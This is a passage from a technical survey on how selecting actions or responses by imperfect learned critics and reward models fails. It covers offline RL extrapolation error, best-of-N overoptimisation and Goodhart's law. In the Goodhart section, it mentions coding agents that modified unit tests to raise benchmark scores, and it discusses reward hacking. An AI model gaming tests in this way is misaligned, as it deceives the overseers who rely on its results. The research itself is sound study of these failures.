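Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a large dataset does not guarantee a good choice. For any dataset size of at least 500 samples, there is a problem in which the best action makes up about 91% of the expected data, but the greedy choice loses almost 0.3 on average. The problem can change with the size of the dataset. In any single problem with a fixed list of actions that all keep appearing in the data, the bad actions would eventually get enough trials. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an even more lopsided example, in which all but one of the N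 samples come from the best action.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use the term "spurious correlation" in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* for the link between an agent's choice of action and the errors in the value estimates it used to choose. They note that this correlation gets worse in tasks with many steps, because a dataset is less likely to cover every action well in every state.

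### Actions missing from the data

The extreme case is an action with no data. Training fits the critic's estimates for recorded actions, but the maximum in the Q-learning target is taken over every action available in the next state, including those that nobody ever took there. The critic extrapolates their values from other examples, and bootstrapping passes any overestimates back to earlier actions. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving agents from fixed datasets to live training, adds that training the policy on these inflated estimates can then lead it to choose more such actions.

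Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this training evaluates the critic on unfamiliar actions but never on unfamiliar states, because the next state always comes from the data. Once the agent starts acting, an unfamiliar action can also take it to a state that isn't in the data.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call these mistakes extrapolation error. In one test of its effects, they used the DDPG algorithm to train two agents at the same time on identical data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Only one agent controlled the robot and collected the data, and the other performed much worse in every run.

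The agents had the same algorithm and data, so neither can explain the difference. They differed in whether they could correct their estimates by trying the actions they overrated.

DDPG failed to learn the task even when Fujimoto and colleagues trained it on a million steps from an expert policy. It quickly learned to take actions the expert would not take, and its value estimates diverged.

Results reported by Kumar and colleagues suggest that expert data can be worse than random data for an ordinary critic. The table compares SAC with simple imitation on three simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour:

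| Robot | SAC, random data | SAC, expert data | Imitation, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 30.5 | −1.9 | 107.0 |
| Hopper | 11.3 | 0.7 | 109.0 |
| Walker | 4.1 | −0.3 | 125.7 |

Random data contain the results of many actions, including bad ones. An expert's data contain few bad actions, so the critic has little evidence that they are bad. Imitation does not need that evidence because it never evaluates those actions. The difference between the two datasets is small for Walker, where SAC failed with both.

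### Failure without any noise

An agent that collects its own data can also end up relying on estimates its training did not fit. Young and Sutton (2020) construct an example with no randomness in the rewards and no bootstrapping in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*.

The agent starts by going left or right. Going left leads through states B and D, with rewards of 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. Going right leads through C and E, with rewards of −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The critic is too simple to tell all the states apart. It has one shared estimate for B and E, and another for C and D. After each round of training, the agent compares B with C to decide which way to go:

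| State | True value | Estimate after always going right | Estimate after always going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (left) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C (right) | 2 | 2 | −1 |

If the agent has been going right, the critic correctly values E at 3 but gives B the same estimate. Going left now looks better, so the agent switches. The critic then correctly values D at −1 and gives C the same estimate. Going left still looks better, so the agent keeps doing it and earns nothing.

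In both cases, the critic's estimates are exactly right for the states on the agent's current path, so checking predictions against outcomes there would find no error. Trying both directions doesn't help either, because the estimate for B is always exactly 1 higher than the estimate for C, whatever proportion the agent mixes them in. The problem goes away if the critic can give each state its own estimate and the agent visits them all.

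### Learning from fixed datasets since 2018

Much of the research on offline reinforcement learning, which is learning from a fixed dataset, tries to avoid choosing actions that the dataset covers poorly. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an early method, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning). It trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts each proposal slightly to raise its estimated value, and takes the one with the highest estimate.

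BCQ imitates the data when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited. In the original experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the policy behind the data on every task, although plain imitation did better when the data came from an expert. But a year later, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that when all the data came from a single policy, existing offline methods did not outperform it.

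Kumar and colleagues changed the critic instead. Their method, CQL (conservative Q-learning), adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α × (average Q̂ for the policy's actions − average Q̂ for the data's actions)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. The two effects cancel when the policy takes actions as often as they appear in the data, so the penalty mainly affects actions that the policy takes more often than that.

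The CQL paper compares CQL with another common precaution, training several critics and using the lowest of their estimates. On data from a moderately skilled Hopper policy, the lower of two critics' estimates exceeded the learned policy's true value by about 26 trillion. The excess was about 440 million with four critics, over a trillion with ten, and 885,000 with 20. CQL underestimated the value by about 7. It scored 58.0 on this dataset, compared with 29.0 for imitation and 0.8 for SAC. Taking the lowest estimate, like measuring disagreement, cannot remove an error that all the critics share.

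Newer work still starts from the same problem. *SMAC* sorts most current methods into three groups: those that keep the policy close to the data, those that restrict the actions used in training targets, and those that lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) also describes it as common to keep policy changes close to actions the data support. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes training targets from actions whose value estimates are less uncertain, so that smaller errors enter each update.

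*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that the critic may not need special treatment if an imitation policy proposes every candidate, as in best-of-N, because the critic then only has to rank actions similar to those in the data. The paper reports strong results with an ordinary Q-learning critic. Its approach is close to BCQ's original design, which Xu and colleagues describe as a standard example of best-of-N.

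The argument depends on how often the imitation policy proposes bad actions whose values the critic estimates noisily. With the values and noise from the fifty-action example, an agent choosing among 100 candidates would pick a bad one about 2% of the time if one proposal in 100 were bad, and 64% of the time if half were.

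## What happens as selection presses harder?

In the earlier example with sound and bad actions, extra candidates helped at first and then did harm. Whether they help or harm in practice depends on the critic, the base policy and the optimisation pressure, which is how hard the agent searches. Researchers measure this pressure in several ways.

### Measuring the pressure

For best-of-N, the simplest measure of selection pressure is N. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the base policy. So in any state, best-of-4 is at most four times as likely as the base policy to take a particular action.

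To compare best-of-N with other methods, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choices and the base policy. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's proposals that the critic ranks below a given action. For a single proposal, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of N proposals, its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection makes the action more likely. Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the chosen actions gives

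KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

or less if some actions tie. The unit is the nat. The divergence is 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 8.01 at N = 8,192. The formula has no term for the critic's accuracy, so a fixed critic that ranks actions arbitrarily moves the choice just as far from the base policy as a perfect critic would.

Divergence from the base behaviour adds up over a series of decisions. A language model that picks one response out of 8,192 makes a single choice, which moves it 8 nats from its base behaviour. A robot that picks among four candidates 40 times during a task can end up 25 nats away, so selection pressure can be high even with few candidates per decision.

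When an agent follows the critic's gradient, the selection pressure is the number of steps it takes or the guidance strength, which is 1/β in the formula for steering a base policy. Neither has a fixed conversion to N. Following the gradient also has no built-in limit on how much it can raise an action's probability.

Zhou and colleagues found that stronger guidance improved success considerably in most of their simulated robot tasks, but too much pushed actions away from the training data and lowered success. They also tried a cruder method that takes the gradient at half-finished actions, which the critic never saw in training. It reached higher estimated values than best-of-N but performed poorly, and its actions were further from the training data than those of any other gradient method they compared.

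### Why more candidates help and then hurt

Huang and colleagues derive how the benefit and the harm combine when a language model chooses one response to a prompt. They start from the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses:

ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²], with y drawn from the base policy

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and r is the true reward. They then measure coverage by comparing the base policy with a better policy, π*:

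C = E[π*(y)/π_base(y)], with y drawn from π*

Suppose the base policy solves a maths problem 10% of the time, and π* gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one. Every correct answer is then ten times as likely under π*, so C = 10. If the base policy were right only once in 1,000 attempts, C would be 1,000.

A large C means that a small average error says little about the good responses. Averaging over π* is the same as averaging over the base policy with each response weighted by w = π*(y)/π_base(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

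average error size under π* ≤ √(E[w²] · ε²) = √(C·ε²)

because the average of w² under the base policy equals C. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and C is 100, the scores for π*'s responses could be wrong by 0.1 on average.

No selection method can avoid this problem in general. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base policy allows, there is a combination of true rewards and reward model for which the regret relative to π* is at least

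¼ √(C·ε²)

This limit applies however many candidates the method examines.

For best-of-N, they prove an upper limit on regret. Leaving out constant factors, it is

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that the candidates include nothing as good as π*'s responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers the reward model's errors and comes from the same inequality as before. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the average of w² for best-of-N is at most N.

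For example, let R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the logarithm as well as the constants:

| Candidates N | Missing good responses | Reward model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest at about 160 candidates. A more accurate reward model raises the best N and lowers the upper limit on regret at that N, but this limit shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the general lower limit shrinks in proportion to ε. If the error falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit falls by a factor of only 100. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do this badly, and that in some problems its regret keeps growing roughly as √N. They also propose a pessimistic sampling method whose guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

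Best-of-N has a better guarantee if no single response is much more likely under π* than under the base policy. Let C∞ be the largest value of π*/π_base. The first term then becomes R·exp(−N/C∞), which shrinks much faster as N grows. In the maths example, the ratio is 10 for every correct answer, so C∞ is 10. With 50 candidates and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to about 0.08, less than half the lowest total in the table.

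These limits describe the worst case, so they do not imply that extra candidates must do harm. The earlier reward model is exact for 999 responses in 1,000 and scores the other one 10 points too high. With four candidates, an overrated response is chosen 0.4% of the time, rising to 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. If the model instead scored that response 10 points too low, the mean squared error would be the same, but the error would rarely make the chosen response worse. Where the curve turns down depends on the upper tail of the error distribution, that is, on how often large overestimates occur.

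### Measured curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its scores. As they selected harder with a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the curve

d(α − βd), with d = √KL

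where α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

Huang and colleagues' newer measurements use questions with known answers, so they do not need a model to judge the responses. For each problem in one set, the elementary-school maths problems of GSM8K, they generated about 20,000 responses from a base model and repeatedly drew N of them at random. With OASST, the smallest of their four reward models, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N increased, while the average score of the chosen response kept rising.

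The table gives the change in accuracy between a single response and best-of-8,192. The changes are relative, so going from 50% to 55% correct would count as +10%. The reward models run from smallest to largest, left to right:

| Base model | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
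| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

The selection pressure is about 8 nats in every cell, yet only OASST left the models less accurate than they were at the start. So no value of N is too high for every critic. Even where accuracy at N = 8,192 is above its starting level, it may have peaked at a smaller N, although Huang and colleagues found that it rose throughout for some pairs of base model and reward model.

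Selecting with OASST, the weakest reward model, did harm in some cases, but it raised Llama-3-3B's accuracy on college maths and chemistry questions by about 17%, though with a standard error of about 10. The four reward models differ in more than size, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The tests check only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

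### A robot that fails with four candidates

In these experiments, selection became harmful only with a weak reward model and many candidates. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, report a much more sudden failure. They tested MolmoAct2, a robot model with 5.5 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Pro's four suites of simulated tasks under five visual conditions. The base policy succeeded in 75.0% of trials, but success fell to 4.3% when a learned critic chose among four proposed movements by picking the one it rated highest.

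More candidates made it worse:

| Suite | Base policy | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Predicted advantage at N = 4, 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

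The predicted advantage is the highest estimate among the candidates minus their average estimate. Kim and colleagues regard a rise in predicted advantage combined with a fall in success as characteristic of over-optimisation. The fall in success is the real evidence. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the highest of a larger group tends to be further above the average even when the critic is perfect. For normally distributed estimates, the expected distance is 1.03 standard deviations with four candidates, 1.42 with eight and 1.77 with sixteen, and the figures in the table grow at a broadly similar rate.

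Kim and colleagues trained their critic to estimate the return from taking an action and then following the base policy. If those estimates were exact, choosing the action with the highest estimate at every step could not lower the expected return. Either the critic's errors or a fault in the experiment must therefore be responsible for this result. Kim and colleagues confirmed that best-of-N used the same critic as their other methods, combined its ten networks in the same way, ranked higher estimates as better and drew its candidates independently.

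Their explanation is that the critic is reliable only near the actions in its limited training data. As N grows, selection increasingly favours rare proposals whose values the critic overestimates. Methods that follow the critic's gradient make small corrections around the base policy's usual actions, where the critic has more data.

This fits the decline from 10.4% to 0.6% on the Goal suite, but it doesn't explain the drop from 75.4% to 10.4%, because a group of four candidates rarely contains anything unusual. The problem is especially clear in the trials with unaltered images, where the base policy failed 2.8% of the time and best-of-4 failed 91.8% of the time. Best-of-4 can make an action at most four times as likely in any given state. If each failure came from one disastrous action, and the robot otherwise passed through its usual states, best-of-4 would fail at most about 11% of the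 time.

Most of the damage must therefore have come from many choices together, possibly through a consistent bias in the critic. Suppose each proposed movement strays randomly to the left or right, and the critic gives higher estimates to movements that stray left. Over 25 choices, the base policy's deviations mostly cancel, leaving a typical drift of 5 standard deviations. The highest-rated of four candidates strays left by about one standard deviation on average, so the total drift is about 26. Going from one candidate to four also adds more drift per choice than going from four to sixteen, so the collapse could be nearly complete at N = 4.

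A real robot policy would correct some of this drift, because it observes where the arm has ended up. The explanation must also cover why the gradient methods did not fail, even though they follow the same critic at every choice. They may have moved the actions by much less than the usual spread between candidates. Or the critic might score small changes to a movement accurately but be unreliable for comparing different ways of doing the task.

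Kim and colleagues tested their critics before using them. In the LIBERO suites, the critics' estimates were higher in successful trials than in failed ones, and rose over the course of a successful trial. But a critic can show both patterns just by tracking how far the task has progressed. That requires only a good estimate of V, whereas best-of-N requires good estimates of the differences in Q between actions in the same state.

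Using the critic more gently helped only slightly on LIBERO-Pro, where three gradient methods raised success from 75.0% to between 76.0% and 76.2%. Kim and colleagues chose the guidance strength for each suite from the same trials that produced these scores, so the optimizer's curse applies to the scores too. In a fairer test, they chose the strength for each task from the results on the other tasks. Averaged over the four suites, their own method then scored about 75.3%, and the method from Zhou and colleagues scored 75.8%.

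Gradient guidance helped more clearly in other experiments. On the original LIBERO tasks with SmolVLA, a smaller robot model, Kim and colleagues' method was still 2.8 percentage points above the base policy in the fairer test. On a real robot arm, it raised successes from 50 to 63 out of 75 trials, with a guidance strength chosen in simulation.

Best-of-N did not make success rates collapse on the other benchmarks either. With SmolVLA, it changed average success on LIBERO from 67.9% to 68.4%, and with a third robot model, π0.5, it raised success on RoboCasa from 44.0% to 45.6%. The researchers again picked the best N from the same trials, so even these gains may be partly luck. The critics had the same design and training method as the ones that failed with MolmoAct2.

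A high success rate cannot fully explain the failure with MolmoAct2, because SmolVLA succeeded in 89.6% of trials on the Object suite and best-of-8 did no harm there. The MolmoAct2 critics may have been worse. Fine-tuning each robot model to follow its critic raised SmolVLA's average success from 67.9% to 72.7% but lowered MolmoAct2's from 75.0% to 56.3%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of fine-tuning such a large model.

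### A robot that improves up to 32 candidates

Korniak and colleagues got the opposite result using π0.5 to pick up household objects in simulation. They tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates on four tasks, with a separate critic for each task. Success generally rose with the number of candidates and was highest on average at 32, but it improved little beyond 8. Choosing among 32 candidates took 3.5 times as long as producing one action, while choosing among 8 took 1.6 times as long.

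The two studies differ in many ways, and neither was designed to explain the other's results. One important difference is whether the critic got feedback on the actions it helped select. Korniak and colleagues trained their critic over ten rounds, and in each round the robot collected 20 new attempts at the task using best-of-N, which gave the critic a chance to correct its overestimates. Kim and colleagues trained each critic once on the base policy's attempts and then left it unchanged.

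Feedback probably helps, but another test by Korniak and colleagues suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. On LIBERO, they varied the number of rounds while keeping the total amount of data and training fixed. Success improved with more rounds, but they describe the trend as gentle. With only one round, all the data are collected before the critic has learned anything, which is close to Kim and colleagues' procedure. If a lack of feedback were enough to cause a collapse, the single-round version should have done very badly.

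Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that a critic can work without feedback if it has enough data. With critics trained on fixed datasets of 100 million steps, best-of-16 did better than best-of-4. Performance got worse on some tasks when they trained the critic on half or a quarter of the data, though that test used the critic's gradient rather than best-of-N.

The critics' inputs also differ. Korniak and colleagues' critic receives the robot model's internal representation of the images and instructions. Kim and colleagues' critics learn to interpret camera images from scratch, using small networks and data from only one task. With few examples, such a network may fit details unrelated to success. Network design also affected success within Korniak and colleagues' study, where adding shortcut connections between layers raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

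The reward might seem to matter too. Korniak and colleagues' robot receives −1 at every step until it succeeds, whereas Kim and colleagues' robot receives a reward only at the end. But if success takes k more steps and the final reward is 1, the two returns are

−(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) and γᵏ

With the same discount factor, an action's value under the step penalty is its value under the final reward multiplied by a positive constant and shifted, so both rewards rank actions identically. They can still affect learning differently. Under the step penalty, a value near zero is an optimistic estimate for an unfamiliar action, so the robot is likely to try the action and learn its true value. Under the final reward, zero is the lowest possible value, so the same estimate is pessimistic. Optimistic estimates are useful when feedback can correct them, but they are risky when the critic is never updated,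 because the errors remain.

Both studies used pessimistic value estimates, so pessimism does not distinguish them. Korniak and colleagues took the lowest estimate from a group of networks, and Kim and colleagues took the average of ten estimates minus half their standard deviation.

The base policies also differed in how much they could improve. π0.5 succeeded in about 30% of attempts before training, so some of its proposals were probably much better than others. MolmoAct2 succeeded 97.2% of the time with unaltered images, so most of its proposals must have been almost equally good. Noise in the critic could easily determine how they ranked, and the small losses from choosing slightly worse proposals could add up over a whole task.

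Korniak and colleagues got their rising curve with critics that each learned a single task. But when they trained one critic on 64 LIBERO tasks at once, best-of-N barely improved on the base policy. On LIBERO, training the critic for longer sometimes lowered success.

Two experiments with MolmoAct2 would narrow down the cause. The first is to execute one of the four candidates at random, which should restore the base policy's 75% success rate. If it does not, the fault lies outside the critic. The second is to retrain the critic with the failed best-of-4 trials added to its training data, then test it again. A large recovery would suggest the critic had lacked examples of the mistakes its own errors caused.

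## Is this Goodhart's law?

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A critic's estimate is a measure of value, and a greedy agent makes it a target, so researchers often cite Goodhart's law when a learned critic fails.

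The law covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds, using "goal" for what someone wants and "metric" for what they select by:

- **Regressional:** the metric is the goal plus random noise. Selecting a high metric also selects high noise, so the goal turns out lower than the metric suggests.
- **Extremal:** the metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but selection leads to extreme cases where it does not. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.
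- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that changes the metric without changing the goal to match. A teacher who alters test scores raises the metric, but the students learn nothing.
- **Adversarial:** another agent exploits the metric for its own ends. In colonial India, a reward for dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them.

### Which kinds fit a learned critic?

| Failure | Closest kind | What does not fit |
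|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is equally noisy | Regressional | The highest estimate is still the best choice |
| Estimates of bad actions are noisier | Regressional | Selecting harder can lower the true value |
| The data lack some actions | Extremal | The missing actions may be quite ordinary |
| A reward model scores length instead of quality | Causal | Best-of-N selects responses but does not change what the policy writes |
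| Q-learning trains on its own highest estimates | None | The metric changes as the agent maximises it |
| A flat critic slows PPO | None | PPO does not search for the highest estimate |

The earlier example with sound and bad actions meets Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of regressional Goodhart, because choosing the action with the highest estimate also selects for noise. In their simple model, every option has the same amount of noise, and options with a higher metric are better on average. In the example, however, the average true value of the chosen action fell from 0.90 with four candidates to 0.08 with 256.

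*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, and suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to beat because you can "just use Bayes!" But Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, described earlier, often improves the forecast without changing which action is chosen.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training a policy against those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

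The adversarial kind is the hardest to apply. A search for high estimates can find a critic's errors as effectively as an opponent would, but those errors can exist without an opponent. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the models in their experiments were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Since then, coding agents have modified unit tests to improve their benchmark scores. This could be causal or adversarial, depending on whether we treat the agent as the developer's tool or as a separate party with its own goal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, criticises the adversarial kind as too broad. In a reply, Manheim says that failures with several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

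### Errors in the estimate and errors in the objective

Writers on AI alignment use "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. An agent that maximises a proxy favours actions the proxy overrates, whether the error is in the estimate or in the stated objective itself (misspecification).

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons a trained model falls short of its stated objective: the network cannot represent the ideal solution, the data are limited, and training stops before finding the best fit. A larger network, more data and longer training can reduce these errors, but not misspecification, which is the gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

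Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. Its reward depends only on speed, but people also care about their flower beds:

| Route | Stated reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Flower beds | 10.01 | 4.01 |
| Long way round | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the critic predicts the stated reward perfectly, the robot drives through the flower beds, and its regret is 5.99. Comparing predicted rewards with received ones would reveal no error. More data of the same kind would confirm the critic's estimates, and a training method that widened the gaps between those estimates would make the robot more likely to take the wrong route.

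Adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each estimate would help, because the robot would then take the pavement about 47% of the time and its average regret would fall to about 3.2.

The flower beds and the pavement differ by only 0.01 in stated reward but by 5.99 in true value. The earlier finding that confusing nearly equal actions does little harm applies only when their true values are nearly equal, and actions with similar stated rewards can have very different true values.

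*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that such pairs can arise because a reward compresses many considerations into one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks. Adding even a tiny bonus for brevity will then make the shorter one score higher.

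The harm can be greater when the omitted consideration competes for resources. Suppose an agent divides ten units of effort between speed and care. The true value is √speed + √care, but the reward counts only √speed. Moving the last unit from care to speed raises the reward from 3.00 to 3.16 and lowers the true value from 4.00 to 3.16. An exact maximiser always makes that move. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a more general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that when an AI uses resources optimally, leaving some human preferences out of its goal can be catastrophic.

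Caution based on uncertainty may not solve this problem. An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions might stay off the flower beds early in training. But as it collects data, it becomes certain about the stated reward and stops being cautious, even though that reward is still misspecified.

### Selection with normally distributed errors

Choosing by an imperfect estimate can still work well, even under strong selection. In the earlier ten-action example, true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.41. If there are 100 actions instead of ten, the highest estimate averages about 3.55. On average, half of that is error, so the chosen action's expected true value is about 1.77.

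| Candidates N | Estimate of the chosen action | Its true value | Best true value available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

Overestimation, regret and the true value of the chosen action all grow with N, so a growing difference between predicted and actual value does not by itself show that an agent has optimised too hard.

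*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that still picks better options is still a good measure. The measure does get worse in one sense, though. The correlation between estimate and true value is 0.71 across all actions but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest estimates, because the estimates in that group are all similar while the true values still vary a lot.

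Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign": the correlation falls towards zero, but the true value keeps rising. They also allow the error to depend on the true value. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between the two. Among actions whose estimates exceed a high threshold m, the expected true value is about

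m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is m/2, which matches the example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive result. If the errors are larger and tend to be highest for bad actions, the result can be negative, as with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, where it is −m/4.

The estimates in this new case are still normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of 100 still averages 3.55, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the estimates alone. But the true value of the action with the highest estimate now averages −0.89 instead of 1.77, which is worse than picking at random.

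### Why the tails of the errors matter

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and its estimated value is 10. The error is 9 if the action is worth 1, and 10 if it is worth 0. If an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9, the action is probably worth 1. If the two errors are almost equally common, the action is still almost equally likely to be worth 0 or 1.

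The table gives the expected true value for three error distributions: a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power law with density proportional to 1/x⁴ for errors of at least 1.

| Estimate | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
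| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With normally distributed errors, a higher estimate is always better evidence of a good action. With exponential errors, an estimate above 2 is no better evidence than an estimate of 2. With power-law errors, an estimate of 100 is barely better than no estimate, because errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*. With exponential errors, selecting harder eventually stops helping, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, the expected true value rises, then falls back to what it would be without selection. Among the highest estimates, the correlation between estimated and true value becomes negative, which they call the strong form.

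The negative correlation arises because worse actions need larger errors to pass the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. With the power law in the table and a threshold of 10, the actions that pass have an average estimate of 15 if they are worth 0 and 14.5 if they are worth 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use these names differently. They call the result "strong" only when the true value falls to its minimum, and "weak" when it just falls back to its ordinary average, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case.

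A heavy tail is not always harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the true values have a heavier power-law tail than the errors, the correlation between estimated and true values among the highest estimates approaches 1, because an extreme estimate then usually reflects an extreme true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how hard to select. If a metric's correlation with the goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be harmful. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49% or so, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is far too strict when errors are normally distributed. In the example above, the correlation was 0.71, so the rule would allow no selection at all, yet the best of 100 was much better than a random choice. In one of their own examples, where both the goal and the errors follow power laws, the strong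 form appears only when selecting about one option in four million, while the rule would have set the limit near one in 256.

In their simulation of a recommendation system, a user's tastes drift towards content they have already seen, but the test used to choose an algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. More runs of the same test would not have corrected this, because each run would have underestimated the drift.

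### What a KL penalty can prevent

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

average score − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty follows the distribution described earlier for steering by a critic. In the normal example with independent errors, it raises the average score by 2/β and the average true value by 1/β, so weakening the penalty increases both.

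*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy could then behave like the base policy 99.99% of the time and produce responses scoring above 100,000 the other 0.01% of the time. This would raise the average score by about 15, with a divergence from the base policy of only 0.0024 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.07.

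As the threshold rises, the average score can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. If the true values are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values quickly become rare, a small divergence can hardly change their average. The policy then gets a very high score but is no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in this result the true value fails to improve rather than falling.

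They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They expect that ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which could also raise the true value. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or keep it near a target.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. They find a similar division between heavy and light tails when an agent picks at random among all actions that score above a high threshold, so the result does not depend on using a KL penalty.

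Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and the other called Starling (7 billion parameters). The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to interpret.

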